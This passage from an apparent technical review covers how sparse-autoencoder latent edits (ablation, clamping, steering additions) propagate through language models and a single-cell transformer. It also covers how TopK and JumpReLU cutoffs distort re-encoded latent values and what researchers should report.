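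*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a latent's decoder direction matches a feature, but the encoder never activates the latent when the feature is present. Ablating that latent would do nothing, while clamping it could still produce the feature. The paper therefore uses a toy model with known features to ablate each latent on inputs that contain only the matching feature and clamp it on inputs that lack the feature. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) notes that ablation removes only what the decoder writes, so it cannot confirm a claim about which inputs activate the latent.

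### How an edit changes the pre-activations

Let $w_i$ be the encoder vector of latent $i$ and $b_i$ its bias, so that its pre-activation is $p_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$. Adding $c$ units of decoder direction $d_j$ gives

$$p_i' = w_i \cdot (h + c\,d_j) + b_i = p_i + c\,(w_i \cdot d_j).$$

Each pre-activation changes by $c$ times the dot product of that latent's encoder vector and the added direction $d_j$. This is exact for edits of any size, because every step before the activation function is linear. Editing one latent also changes the pre-activation of every other latent whose encoder vector has a nonzero dot product with $d_j$. The changes from editing several latents add together.

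Each unit of the edited latent's decoder direction that an edit adds changes the latent's own pre-activation by $g = w_j \cdot d_j$, the overlap between its encoder and decoder directions. Suppose $g$ is 0.9 and the researcher clamps the latent from 2 to 10. The edit adds 8 units, the pre-activation rises by 7.2, and re-encoding returns 9.2. If the latent was inactive with a pre-activation of −3, the clamp adds 10 units and re-encoding returns only 6. The clamp worked as intended in both cases, even though re-encoding did not return 10.

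An encoder can reconstruct ordinary activations well even when $g$ is not 1. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, split an active latent's value into four parts:

$$z_i = (w_i\cdot d_i)\,z_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i \cdot d_j)\,z_j + b_i + w_i\cdot e.$$

A latent's pre-activation is the sum of contributions from the latent itself, the other active latents, the bias and the error term $e$. A latent with a value of 10 might get 9 from itself, 2.5 from other latents, −2 from the bias and 0.5 from the error term. Doubling only this latent adds 9 to its pre-activation, so re-encoding the edited activation gives 19 instead of 20.

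Costa and Tolooshams measured these overlaps in residual-stream dictionaries at layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs (which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones). When the encoder and decoder had separate weights, latents that were often strongly active together tended to have decoder directions with positive overlap, but the overlap between one latent's encoder vector and the other's decoder direction stayed close to zero. Khan and colleagues used the similarity between decoder directions to estimate how far an edit spreads to neighbouring latents. That similarity describes the vector entering the model, but it can poorly predict which latents will change on re-encoding.

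These measurements use ordinary activations, not edited ones. Clamping can make a latent active alongside others that rarely occur with it on the same text, and training does less to make the encoder separate such latents.

*Position* (2025) assumes a "round-trip property" in a proof about TopK dictionaries, which means that decoding any set of at most $k$ active latents and encoding the result returns the same values. A dictionary would need this property for edited latents to read back exactly, but the property would not be enough for the edits described here. Keeping the error term adds it to the decoded vector, so the encoder receives a different input. Clamping an inactive latent when $k$ others are already active also produces $k+1$ active latents, and a TopK encoder can return at most $k$.

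*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) warns that encoding only the added vector lets the encoder bias dominate the result, whether the dictionary uses ReLU or JumpReLU. For example, if an edit raises a latent's pre-activation by 3.6 and the latent's bias is −4, encoding the added vector alone gives −0.4, so the latent looks unaffected. Encoding the whole activation before and after the edit, then subtracting the first pre-activation from the second, cancels the bias and gives the correct 3.6.

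### A latent can disappear although its pre-activation rose

In an example with three latents, the edit adds 4 units of the third latent's decoder direction. The table shows the results of applying TopK with $k = 2$ and JumpReLU with a threshold of 2.9 for every latent to the same pre-activations.

| Latent | Overlap with $d_3$ | Pre-activation | TopK value | JumpReLU value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
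| 1 | −0.1 | 5.0 → 4.6 | 5.0 → 4.6 | 5.0 → 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 3.0 → 3.2 | 3.0 → 0 | 3.0 → 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2.8 → 6.4 | 0 → 6.4 | 0 → 6.4 |

TopK sets latent 2 to zero even though its pre-activation rose, because latent 3 has replaced it in the top two. A researcher who looked only at active latents would conclude that the edit suppressed latent 2. With JumpReLU, latent 2's activation increases slightly.

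Latent 3 shows a different distortion. Its value was 0 before the edit, so adding 4 units is the same as clamping it to 4, yet it reads back at 6.4. The activation function had set a pre-activation of 2.8 to 0, and the edit raised that pre-activation by 3.6.

Ablation can have the opposite effect under TopK. Suppose a researcher ablates latent 1 in the original activation, which lowers its pre-activation to 0.5 and leaves the other two unchanged. Latent 3 now enters the top two, and its value goes from 0 to 2.8. At a later layer, this could look like a backup compensating for the ablation, although latent 3's pre-activation is the same and only its rank has changed.

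### Small changes around a JumpReLU threshold

JumpReLU compares each latent only with its own threshold, so one latent cannot displace another. But it exaggerates changes that cross the threshold and hides changes that stay below it. With a threshold of 3:

| Pre-activation | Actual change | Latent value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 → 2.8 | −0.7 | 3.5 → 0 |
| 1.0 → 2.5 | +1.5 | 0 → 0 |
| 2.9 → 3.1 | +0.2 | 0 → 3.1 |
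| 6.0 → 4.5 | −1.5 | 6.0 → 4.5 |

In the first row, the latent appears to be completely removed, although 80% of its pre-activation remains. In the second, the latent appears unchanged, although its pre-activation moved twice as far. Laptev and colleagues' measure of switched-off latents has this problem because their Gemma Scope dictionaries use JumpReLU. A target latent that switches off may have dropped only slightly below its threshold.

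Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced the threshold because a latent's pre-activation can be positive when the feature is absent. A rise in pre-activation from 1.0 to 2.5 may be a weak trace of the feature or a response to something that resembles it, so researchers shouldn't treat every pre-activation as a latent value.

The cutoff can also change the model's output if a researcher inserts another SAE at a later layer. Suppose an earlier edit raises the pre-activation of a latent in the later SAE from 1.0 to 2.5, still below its threshold. If the later SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, that latent contributes nothing, and the model may lose that part of the edit. If the researcher keeps the error term, the change passes through. A clamp on that latent would still treat its old value as 0, so the clamp would add to the earlier change, as an addition would, until the latent crossed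 its threshold.

### BatchTopK and dictionaries converted to JumpReLU

If a researcher re-encoded edited activations with BatchTopK's training rule, an edit to one text could switch off latents in another text of the same batch. The fixed threshold that takes over after training prevents this. Bussmann and colleagues calculate it as

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\{z : z > 0\}\big].$$

Bussmann and colleagues set a threshold by averaging the smallest positive latent value from each of several batches. Minimums of 2.7, 3.0 and 3.3 would give a threshold of 3. As with JumpReLU, an edit can then change the number of active latents, but no latent displaces another. In the dictionary whose counts they plotted, some activations had a single active latent and others more than 80, so a change in the total is not a sign of a problem.

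Researchers can also replace TopK with a fixed threshold after training. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that the fixed threshold gave equally good reconstructions when the number of active latents was below the number used in training, but worse ones above it. Training with several values of $k$ at once (Multi-TopK) removed the difference.

The paper tested unedited activations, but the result matters for edits because a strong edit can push many latents over a fixed threshold. A converted dictionary may then be in the range where it reconstructs poorly. As the three-latent example shows, conversion can also reverse the apparent effect of an edit without changing any encoder or decoder weights.

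### Experiments that re-encode the result of an edit

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, directly re-encoded edited activations from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using TopK dictionaries that keep 256 latents. Morise built a steering vector from decoder directions and added it to the last token's residual stream at layer 16 during a single generation step. He then encoded the stream at layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 31, using a separate dictionary for each layer, and compared how often each latent was active with how often it was active on a target set of questions.

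At every layer, the difference from the target set changed smoothly with the strength of the edit, and it was smallest at roughly similar strengths across layers. This is evidence that an edit can affect later latents in an orderly way. It doesn't show that individual latents change smoothly, because each point is an average over four positions in each of 200 texts, which would hide jumps at individual tokens. The measure also leaves out how strongly a latent is active. And since TopK keeps the number of active latents fixed, each latent that an edit switches on normally displaces another, so part of the measured difference may come from this displacement.

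Morise also used the overlap between encoder vectors and the edit to predict changes in how often latents are active. If latent $i$ is active with probability $q_i$, the predicted change from a small added vector $\delta$ is

$$\Delta q_i \approx \beta\,q_i(1-q_i)\,(w_i\cdot\delta),$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. Steering vectors designed this way beat an SAE baseline on six of seven types of question in Llama. But the formula treats each latent separately, while under TopK a latent's chance of being active also depends on its competitors. Morise's tests on Gemma 2 9B used JumpReLU dictionaries, but they can't show how the activation function matters because the model differed too.

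In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) re-encoded the steered text rather than the edited activation. They steered Gemma 2 2B at layer 12 with each of 16,384 decoder directions, generated 896 continuations of 32 tokens per direction, and ran the finished texts back through the model. They then encoded the resulting activations with the same JumpReLU dictionary and compared each latent's average value with its average on unsteered text.

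Chalnev and colleagues steered with a latent that was active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". The model then wrote the digits of years, and the month latent was not among the ten latents that rose most. If they had re-encoded the edited activation at layer 12, the month latent would almost certainly have risen, because its encoder vector overlaps with its decoder direction. Re-encoding at the edited site mostly checks the dictionary's weights, so re-encoding the text is more useful for measuring a consequence of the edit.

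The largest rise in the same example, 4.58, was in a latent that is active on 45% of tokens and has no clear meaning. The next largest, 1.38, was in a latent for the number two. Ranking latents by change in value can therefore put a frequently active, uninformative latent first.

### Comparing edits across activation functions

No published experiment appears to have applied the same edit to the same model and layer, re-encoded the result under both TopK and JumpReLU, and compared the two. The closest evidence comes from dictionaries trained separately with each function. *AbsTopK* (2025) compared TopK, JumpReLU and its own variant, which keeps the $k$ values largest in magnitude, including negative ones. The variant outperformed both across a set of probing and steering tasks, including spurious correlation removal. The paper attributes this to the negative values, but each dictionary also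 learned its own decoder directions, so the edits differed in more than the activation function.

The number of active latents can greatly affect those directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained SAEs on artificial data with five known features, of which two were active on average. The SAE recovered the features when it had two active latents. When it had an average of 1.8, four of its latents also contained some of the fifth feature if that feature tended to occur with theirs, and a negative amount of it if it tended to be absent when theirs were present. Editing such a latent changes two features at once, whatever the activation function. A comparison of TopK with JumpReLU therefore needs dictionaries of similar sparsity, just as a comparison of sites does.

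Good reconstruction does not rule out this mixing. In a larger artificial example with too few active latents, the trained SAE had a lower squared error (2.73) than a dictionary with the correct features (4.88). At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at every sparsity they tried. However, inserting BatchTopK's reconstructions damaged the model's predictions less than inserting JumpReLU's in only one case, the lowest number of active latents. This difference matters for edits that replace the activation.

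Khan and colleagues suggest that how the dictionary was trained may explain why decoder geometry did not predict the required steering strength among responsive latents in Qwen3 8B. That dictionary used BatchTopK, but this alone cannot explain the result, because the Llama dictionaries in which geometry did predict the required strength also used BatchTopK.

The same coefficient can also produce edits of different sizes. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that every decoder direction it checked in Gemma Scope's JumpReLU dictionary had length 1, while those in Llama Scope's TopK dictionary ranged from 0.87 to 2.14. A coefficient of 10 therefore adds a vector of length 10 in Gemma Scope, but anywhere from 8.7 to 21.4 in Llama Scope. This difference between two published dictionaries doesn't necessarily result from TopK or JumpReLU.

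Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, offer a better way to isolate the role of latent values. They kept the model, the dictionary and the edited latents fixed, and changed only how they calculated the latents' values. In their main task, the model had to choose between "is" and "are" for two sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. For each chosen latent, they subtracted its value on the first sentence from its value on the second, multiplied the difference by the latent's decoder direction and added the result to the first sentence's activation.

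Zhang and colleagues calculated the latents' values once with the ordinary encoder and once with a least-squares fit restricted to the latents that the encoder had left active. The resulting edits could differ in both direction and length. On 304 inputs to Llama 3.1 8B, they first scaled the fitted edit to the same total length as the encoder's edit. The edits' effects on the difference between the two answers' logits still differed by 0.181 on average, and the fitted edit failed to reverse the answer in 11 of the 175 cases where the encoder's edit had reversed it. When they instead matched the edits by the overall shift in the model's output probabilities, the gap fell to 0.021 and both edits led to the same decision in every case.

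Matching the output did not always leave the smallest gap. On 24 inputs that tested "himself" against "herself" in Gemma 2 2B, matching the length at each token left a gap of 0.012, compared with 0.047 for matching the output and 0.085 for matching the total length. On these inputs, the two edits had nearly the same direction but spread their strength differently across tokens. Output matching also uses the model's response on the input being tested, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as a way to diagnose remaining differences.

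This experiment did not test the cutoff because the fit could use only latents that were already active. Researchers could test it by applying TopK and a fixed threshold separately to the same encoder's pre-activations, then making the same ablation or clamp with each set of values. The decoder directions would be identical, so any difference between the edits would come from the activation function. With a fixed addition, the edits would be identical and only the re-encoded values could differ.

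### What to report

Researchers should report the latent's value before and after the edit and the length of the vector they added. For a BatchTopK dictionary, they should also say whether they selected latents across the batch or used the fixed threshold.

Researchers who re-encode after an edit should report each latent's value and pre-activation before and after the edit, along with the cutoff. For JumpReLU, the cutoff is the latent's threshold. For TopK, it is the $k$-th largest pre-activation, which the edit can change. For example, if a TopK latent's value falls from 3.0 to 0 while its pre-activation rises from 3.0 to 3.2 and the cutoff rises from 3.0 to 4.6, readers can tell that another latent displaced it.

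At the edited site, each pre-activation should change by $c\,(w_i\cdot d_j)$, apart from rounding. A larger discrepancy points to a mistake in the code, such as reading the activation before the edit. This check doesn't work at later layers, because the change there no longer depends only on the weights of a single dictionary. For those layers, adding a random vector of the same length as the edit at the edited site would show how much the pre-activations move and how many latents cross the cutoff under any disturbance of that size.

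## Whether to measure the output, the text or the latents of later layers

Re-encoding shows which latents changed after an edit, but not whether the change affected the model's answer. Researchers can also measure the edit's direct effect on the logits, which excludes any response by later blocks, or its total effect, which includes all of those responses. They can also rate the text the model generates with the edit applied. These measurements can give different results for the same edit.

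The table gives four cases. The probabilities count only the two leading tokens, and the model always writes the likelier one.

| What happens after the edit | Later latents | Logits | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two later latents fall by 4; one adds 0.5 per unit to the answer's logit, the other subtracts 0.5 | Both change | No change | No change |
| The added vector raises the answer's logit directly but overlaps with no later encoder vector | No change | Answer rises | May change |
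| The answer's lead shrinks from 6 to 3 | May change | 99.8% → 95.3% | No change |
| The answer's lead of 0.1 becomes a deficit of 0.1 | May barely change | 52.5% → 47.5% | Different from here on |

In the first row, the edit changes later latents but not the output. This can also happen if the latents change at a token that no later attention head reads. The second row shows the reverse, which can also happen if the later dictionary has no latent for what changed, so the change ends up in the error term, or if the latents involved stay below their thresholds.

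The direct effect is a poor basis for comparing layers. In McGrath and colleagues' experiments, which studied whole layers rather than latents, this measure would make the early layers look unimportant despite their large total effect.

Adding the same number to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, so the difference between two logits is safer to report than the change in one.

### Holding later layers fixed

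Researchers can find out how much of an effect is direct by stopping the intermediate layers from responding. Studies of attribution graphs do this with transcoder latents. An attribution graph links the latents that contributed to one prediction, and the weight of each link is the direct effect of one latent on another, excluding routes through other latents. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library for building such graphs.

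The method first runs the model on the unedited prompt. It then holds two things at their recorded values: the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from earlier ones, and the factors by which the normalisations divide. With these fixed, the pre-activation of a target latent $t$ is a weighted sum,

$$p_t = c_t + \sum_s w_{s\to t}\,f_s ,$$

where $f_s$ is the value of an earlier latent $s$, and $c_t$ collects the biases, the token embeddings and the transcoders' errors. The direct effect of $s$ on $t$ is $w_{s\to t}f_s$. One backward pass from the target gives the direct effects of all earlier latents, provided that gradients do not flow through the earlier MLP outputs.

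Suppose a latent with a value of 4 adds 0.5 per unit to a target latent's pre-activation. It also raises an intermediate latent by 1 per unit, and that intermediate latent lowers the target's pre-activation by 0.3 per unit. If the intermediate latent is held fixed, ablating the first latent lowers the target's pre-activation by 2. If the intermediate latent is free to change, it falls by 4, which raises the target's pre-activation by 1.2, so the net drop is only 0.8. The difference of 1.2 is the indirect effect.

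The library also offers several ways to edit latents. One is constrained patching, in which only the edit itself changes the MLP outputs within a chosen range of layers, and the layers after the range respond freely. If the edit works through latents at layer 13 and the range extends past that layer, those latents cannot respond, and most of the effect disappears from the measurement.

Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that, because attention patterns are fixed, the graphs often omit latents that matter for attention. An edit that works by making a head attend to a different word would have no effect in a run with frozen attention. Strong clamps are also a problem because they change the length of the residual stream, and therefore the normalisation factors that the method holds fixed. The direct effect is therefore most useful when compared with the total effect, to determine how much the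 later layers contributed.

### The same ablation on different prompts

Researchers often summarise a latent's effect on the output as a list of the tokens it promotes. This assumes that the latent moves the logits in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption with a method called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis.

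They used three dictionaries with about 65,000 latents each, all trained on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. One used ReLU, one TopK and one Matryoshka BatchTopK. They ablated one latent on up to 64 prompts where it was active and recorded the change in all logits each time. The baseline was the unedited reconstruction, so the error term was missing from both runs. They then scaled each change to length 1, which gives directions $v_1, \dots, v_n$, and averaged the similarity of every pair:

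$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k} v_i\cdot v_k .$$

If the ablation always moves the logits the same way, $C$ is 1. When $C$ was low, they looked for other patterns, such as movement in both directions along one line, or changes confined to a few dimensions.

The largest group of latents came from RAVEL, where a trained mask had selected them for changing the country the model assigns to a city. The table covers those with at least eight usable prompts.

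| Pattern of logit changes | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 5 (0.06%) | 14 (1.2%) | 6 (0.3%) |
| Few dimensions | 1,078 (14.0%) | 424 (36.3%) | 530 (30.3%) |
| Both ways along a line, or several distinct directions | 12 (0.2%) | 11 (0.9%) | 3 (0.2%) |
| Many dimensions or diffuse | 1,860 (24.1%) | 277 (23.7%) | 452 (25.8%) |
| No pattern supported | 4,760 (61.7%) | 441 (37.8%) | 759 (43.4%) |
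| Total | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |

A second group contained latents active on at least 90% of prompts in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a made-up rule. Of 239 selections, three had one consistent direction, three more stayed within a few dimensions, 74 were diffuse, and 159 fitted no pattern.

Yet these latents strongly affected accuracy. In one task, the model had to give the label that the prompt assigned to certain words. When Hoang and colleagues ablated nine TopK latents together, this time keeping the error term, accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. When they ablated random sets of similarly active latents, it averaged 93.6%. A latent that helps the model copy has to promote "apple" on one prompt and "car" on the next, so averaging its logit changes over prompts would cancel much of its effect. The output score of Arad and colleagues uses a fixed list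 of tokens, so it would probably miss such a latent too. Measuring the logit of each prompt's correct answer would find it.

The figures may overstate how inconsistent latents are, because the similarity counts every token in the vocabulary equally. Suppose an ablation always lowers the logit of "France" by 3 and also changes 250,000 other logits by 0.02 each, in a different pattern every time. Together, the small changes form a vector of length 10, so the similarity between two prompts is only about $9/(9+100) = 0.08$, although the effect on "France" is consistent. A researcher who cares about a few tokens could still find this latent useful. The experiment also provides little evidence about strong additions, which may overwhelm differences between prompts that are visible after a single ablation.

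### Encoding the text that the model wrote

Generated text is closest to what people who steer a model care about, but it is noisy because one changed word alters the input for every word that follows. Rating the text for a chosen topic also misses side effects the researcher did not think to look for.

The re-encoding of steered text by Chalnev and colleagues deals with both problems, because it averages over hundreds of continuations and uses a dictionary to summarise them. The result is

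$$y = \mathbb{E}_{\text{steered text}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsteered text}}[f(x)],$$

where $f(x)$ is the vector of latent values at layer 12 when the unsteered model reads the text. The edit is absent from that reading, so it can affect $y$ only through the words that the model wrote.

Re-encoding the steered activations shows how later layers responded to the edit, whereas encoding the text shows only what the model went on to write about. Because $y$ is computed from the text, it is zero on average for an edit that changes many later latents but no words, and it is the same for two edits that work through quite different layers but lead to the same text. Chalnev and colleagues say that they are not studying how latents at early layers affect those at later ones.

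A measurement of the text doesn't depend on how the edit produced it, which is an advantage when comparing sites or layers. A researcher could edit at layer 6, layer 12 or an MLP output and measure all the resulting texts with one dictionary. Latents re-encoded at different layers come from different dictionaries, so their changes have no common scale.

The measurement also leads to a steering method, SAE-targeted steering (SAE-TS). Chalnev and colleagues measured $y$ for 50,000 decoder directions from a larger dictionary, setting each one's strength so that the model's loss rose by 0.5. They then fitted a linear prediction, $\hat y = xM + b$, where $x$ is the steering vector. To promote latent $j$ in the text, they used

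$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j\rVert} - \lambda\,\frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb\rVert}, \qquad \lambda = 1,$$

and rescaled $s$ to length 1. The first term uses the column of $M$ that belongs to latent $j$. The second subtracts a direction associated with $b$, the part of the predicted effect that is the same for every steering vector.

GPT-4o mini rated steered texts on nine topics for relevance and coherence. At each method's best strength, the product of the two ratings averaged 0.36 for SAE-TS, 0.22 for contrastive activation addition and 0.13 for the decoder direction of a relevant latent. The gap was widest for London, where SAE-TS scored 0.54 and the decoder direction scored 0.006. The decoder direction did not make the model mention London even at high strengths. A latent's decoder direction is therefore not always the best way to get its concept into the text, even at the layer the autoencoder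 was trained on.

### Re-encoding at the next layer

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) measures how a latent in GPT-2 Small affects the latents one layer later. It uses residual-stream dictionaries of 24,576 latents at each of the model's 12 layers.

1. Run a batch of text. Record the error term at layer $k$ and the values of all latents at layer $k+1$.
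2. Run the same text again. At layer $k$, encode the activation, set one latent to zero, decode, and add back the recorded error term.
3. Pass the result on to layer $k+1$ and encode it with that layer's dictionary.
4. For each later latent, average the change in value over tokens and take the absolute value of that average.

The fourth step can miss effects that cancel out. If an ablation raises a later latent by 2 on half of the tokens and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the average change is zero. Averaging the absolute changes as well would reveal the effect.

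Balcells and colleagues tested whether latents that are active together also affect each other. For each of four similarity measures, they divided the scores into ten ranges and sampled ten pairs of latents per range at each of the 11 steps between layers. On average, ablating the earlier latent changed the later one more when the pair was more similar. But the relationship was weak, so measuring which latents are active together is a poor substitute for ablating them.

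Over half of latents had no match at the next layer with a correlation of 0.95 or more, and the share rose to 80% in later layers. A check found no sign that the missing features had ended up in the next layer's error term. These results don't prove that the features had left the residual stream, since several new latents may share what one latent represented before. A researcher who re-encodes only the best match would miss the others.

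### Sibling latents

Balcells and colleagues point out that ablating latents one at a time can miss their effects. If two sibling latents can each activate a later latent, the other can still activate it when one is ablated, so neither appears to have any effect. The researchers found likely candidates at layer 0, where one latent is active on names of organisations that contain "Life" and another on terms such as "MetLife" and "Half-Life". Whenever either was active, a "Life" latent at layer 1 almost always was too.

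Ablating both sibling latents, A and B, would reveal the dependence. The table shows how much a later latent with a value of 5 changes, depending on how the next layer uses A and B.

| What the later latent needs | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either A or B | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Both A and B | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Nothing in particular; A adds 2 and B adds 3 | −2 | −3 | −5 |

The joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects when the siblings are redundant, and smaller when the later latent requires both.

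### Overlapping effects in a model of cells

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) provides the largest map of ablation effects on later latents. It studies Geneformer, which is not a language model but an 18-layer transformer whose input tokens are the genes active in a cell. The residual-stream dictionaries used TopK, with 32 of 4,608 latents active.

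Kendiukhov ablated 4,065 latents at layer 5 one at a time in 20 cells and re-encoded the stream at layers 6, 11 and 17. A later latent counted as affected if it changed in a consistent direction and by more than half a standard deviation. Each ablated latent affected 343 later latents on average, for a total of 1,393,850 links. Half of these links were to latents at layer 6, 32% to layer 11 and 18% to layer 17. The effect may fade in later layers, or it may spread over more latents in changes too small to count.

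To test for overlap, Kendiukhov ablated eight triplets of latents, most of them related to the same biological process, and measured latents at layer 17. The ratio

$$R = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|}$$

compares the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones, where each $d$ is a change divided by a standard deviation. It averaged 0.59 for triplets from one process, and the same ratio for pairs averaged 0.74. If each ablation alone had an effect of 1, a pair would have an effect of about 1.5 and a triplet about 1.8. The joint effect was smaller than the sum in 94.1% of 5,000 cases and larger in only seven cases.

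Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy, with each latent carrying a copy of the same information, and concludes that no later latent requires several of these latents at once. The table of siblings suggests nearly the opposite. If the latents were interchangeable copies, ablating all three together would have a larger effect than the sum of their single ablations, while a later latent that needs all three would give a ratio of joint effect to sum of 1/3. The near absence of large joint effects is therefore evidence against the kind of redundancy that hides a latent from single ablations, at least for these triplets.

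The low ratios could also have less interesting explanations. Each triplet contained one latent from each of layers 0, 5 and 11. If the layer 0 latent helps to activate the one at layer 5, ablating both removes some of the same signal twice. The ratio also adds absolute values. If one ablation raises a target by 1 and another lowers it by 1, the joint effect is zero, which counts as overlap even though the two changes add up exactly. Standard deviations can also grow along with the changes, which would shrink the joint figure.

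### Which layer looks most influential

In a companion study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov ablated 30 latents at each of four Geneformer layers and re-encoded the stream at every later layer. The last column gives the links per latent divided by the number of later layers.

| Layer of ablated latents | Later layers | Links per latent | Links per latent and later layer |
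|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 2,459 | 145 |
| 5 | 12 | 1,389 | 116 |
| 11 | 6 | 1,033 | 172 |
| 15 | 2 | 615 | 308 |

Layer 0 is the most influential by total number of links and layer 15 the least, but layer 15 ranks first when each total is divided by the number of later layers. Counting changed latents therefore favours early edits simply because more layers follow them, just as measuring the direct effect favours late edits.

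In 80.1% of the links, ablating the earlier latent lowered the later one. Kendiukhov calls these links inhibitory, but the name is misleading, because the drop means the earlier latent had been raising the later one.

The maps do not show which of these links matter for the model's predictions, and a smaller experiment in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping* suggests that guessing is risky. Kendiukhov took 14 latents that were more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones and amplified each in immature cells. All three latents at layer 17 moved the model's output towards maturity in every cell, but the four at layer 11 moved it away from maturity in most cells. A researcher who re-encoded the activations and saw that an earlier edit had raised one of those layer 11 latents might therefore have predicted the wrong change in the output. The shifts were tiny, however, at around 0.001 to 0.003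 in cosine similarity.

### An edit at a single token

Most steering edits act at every token, which makes it hard to separate an edit's effect within one forward pass from the effects of edits at earlier tokens. Morise avoided this problem in his re-encoding experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by editing only one token, after layer 16. He fed the model a prepared text one token at a time, so its outputs could not change its later inputs.

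To compare the edited activations with the target questions, he used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For a latent that is active with frequency $p$ in one and $q$ in the other, it is

$$j = H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac12 H(p) - \tfrac12 H(q), \qquad H(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

The measure is zero when the two frequencies are equal, and about 0.10 when they are 10% and 50%. Morise summed it over all latents. The sum was smallest at a similar coefficient for layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 31, and rose in a roughly parabolic curve on either side.

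The match suggests that a coefficient chosen at layer 16 also suits later layers. But the curves could be similar even if later layers only carried the added vector forward.

Morise also measured layer 16 at the next token and found little carry-over. The curve looked almost the same as before, but he attributes this to pooling the last four tokens, which still include the edited one. He concludes that steering has to continue at every token to have a lasting effect.

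The experiment's design made this result almost inevitable. The edit came after layer 16, so at the next token, layers up to 16 could use only the activations that earlier tokens had before the edit. With a prepared text, the edit therefore could not affect the measurement there. In a second version, the model chose the token itself, so the edit could affect the measurement by changing that choice. The curves barely changed, but only one of the four pooled tokens could differ. Later layers can use the edited token's activations through attention, so a fairer test would measure layer 20 or above at the next token and leave the edited token out of the pool.
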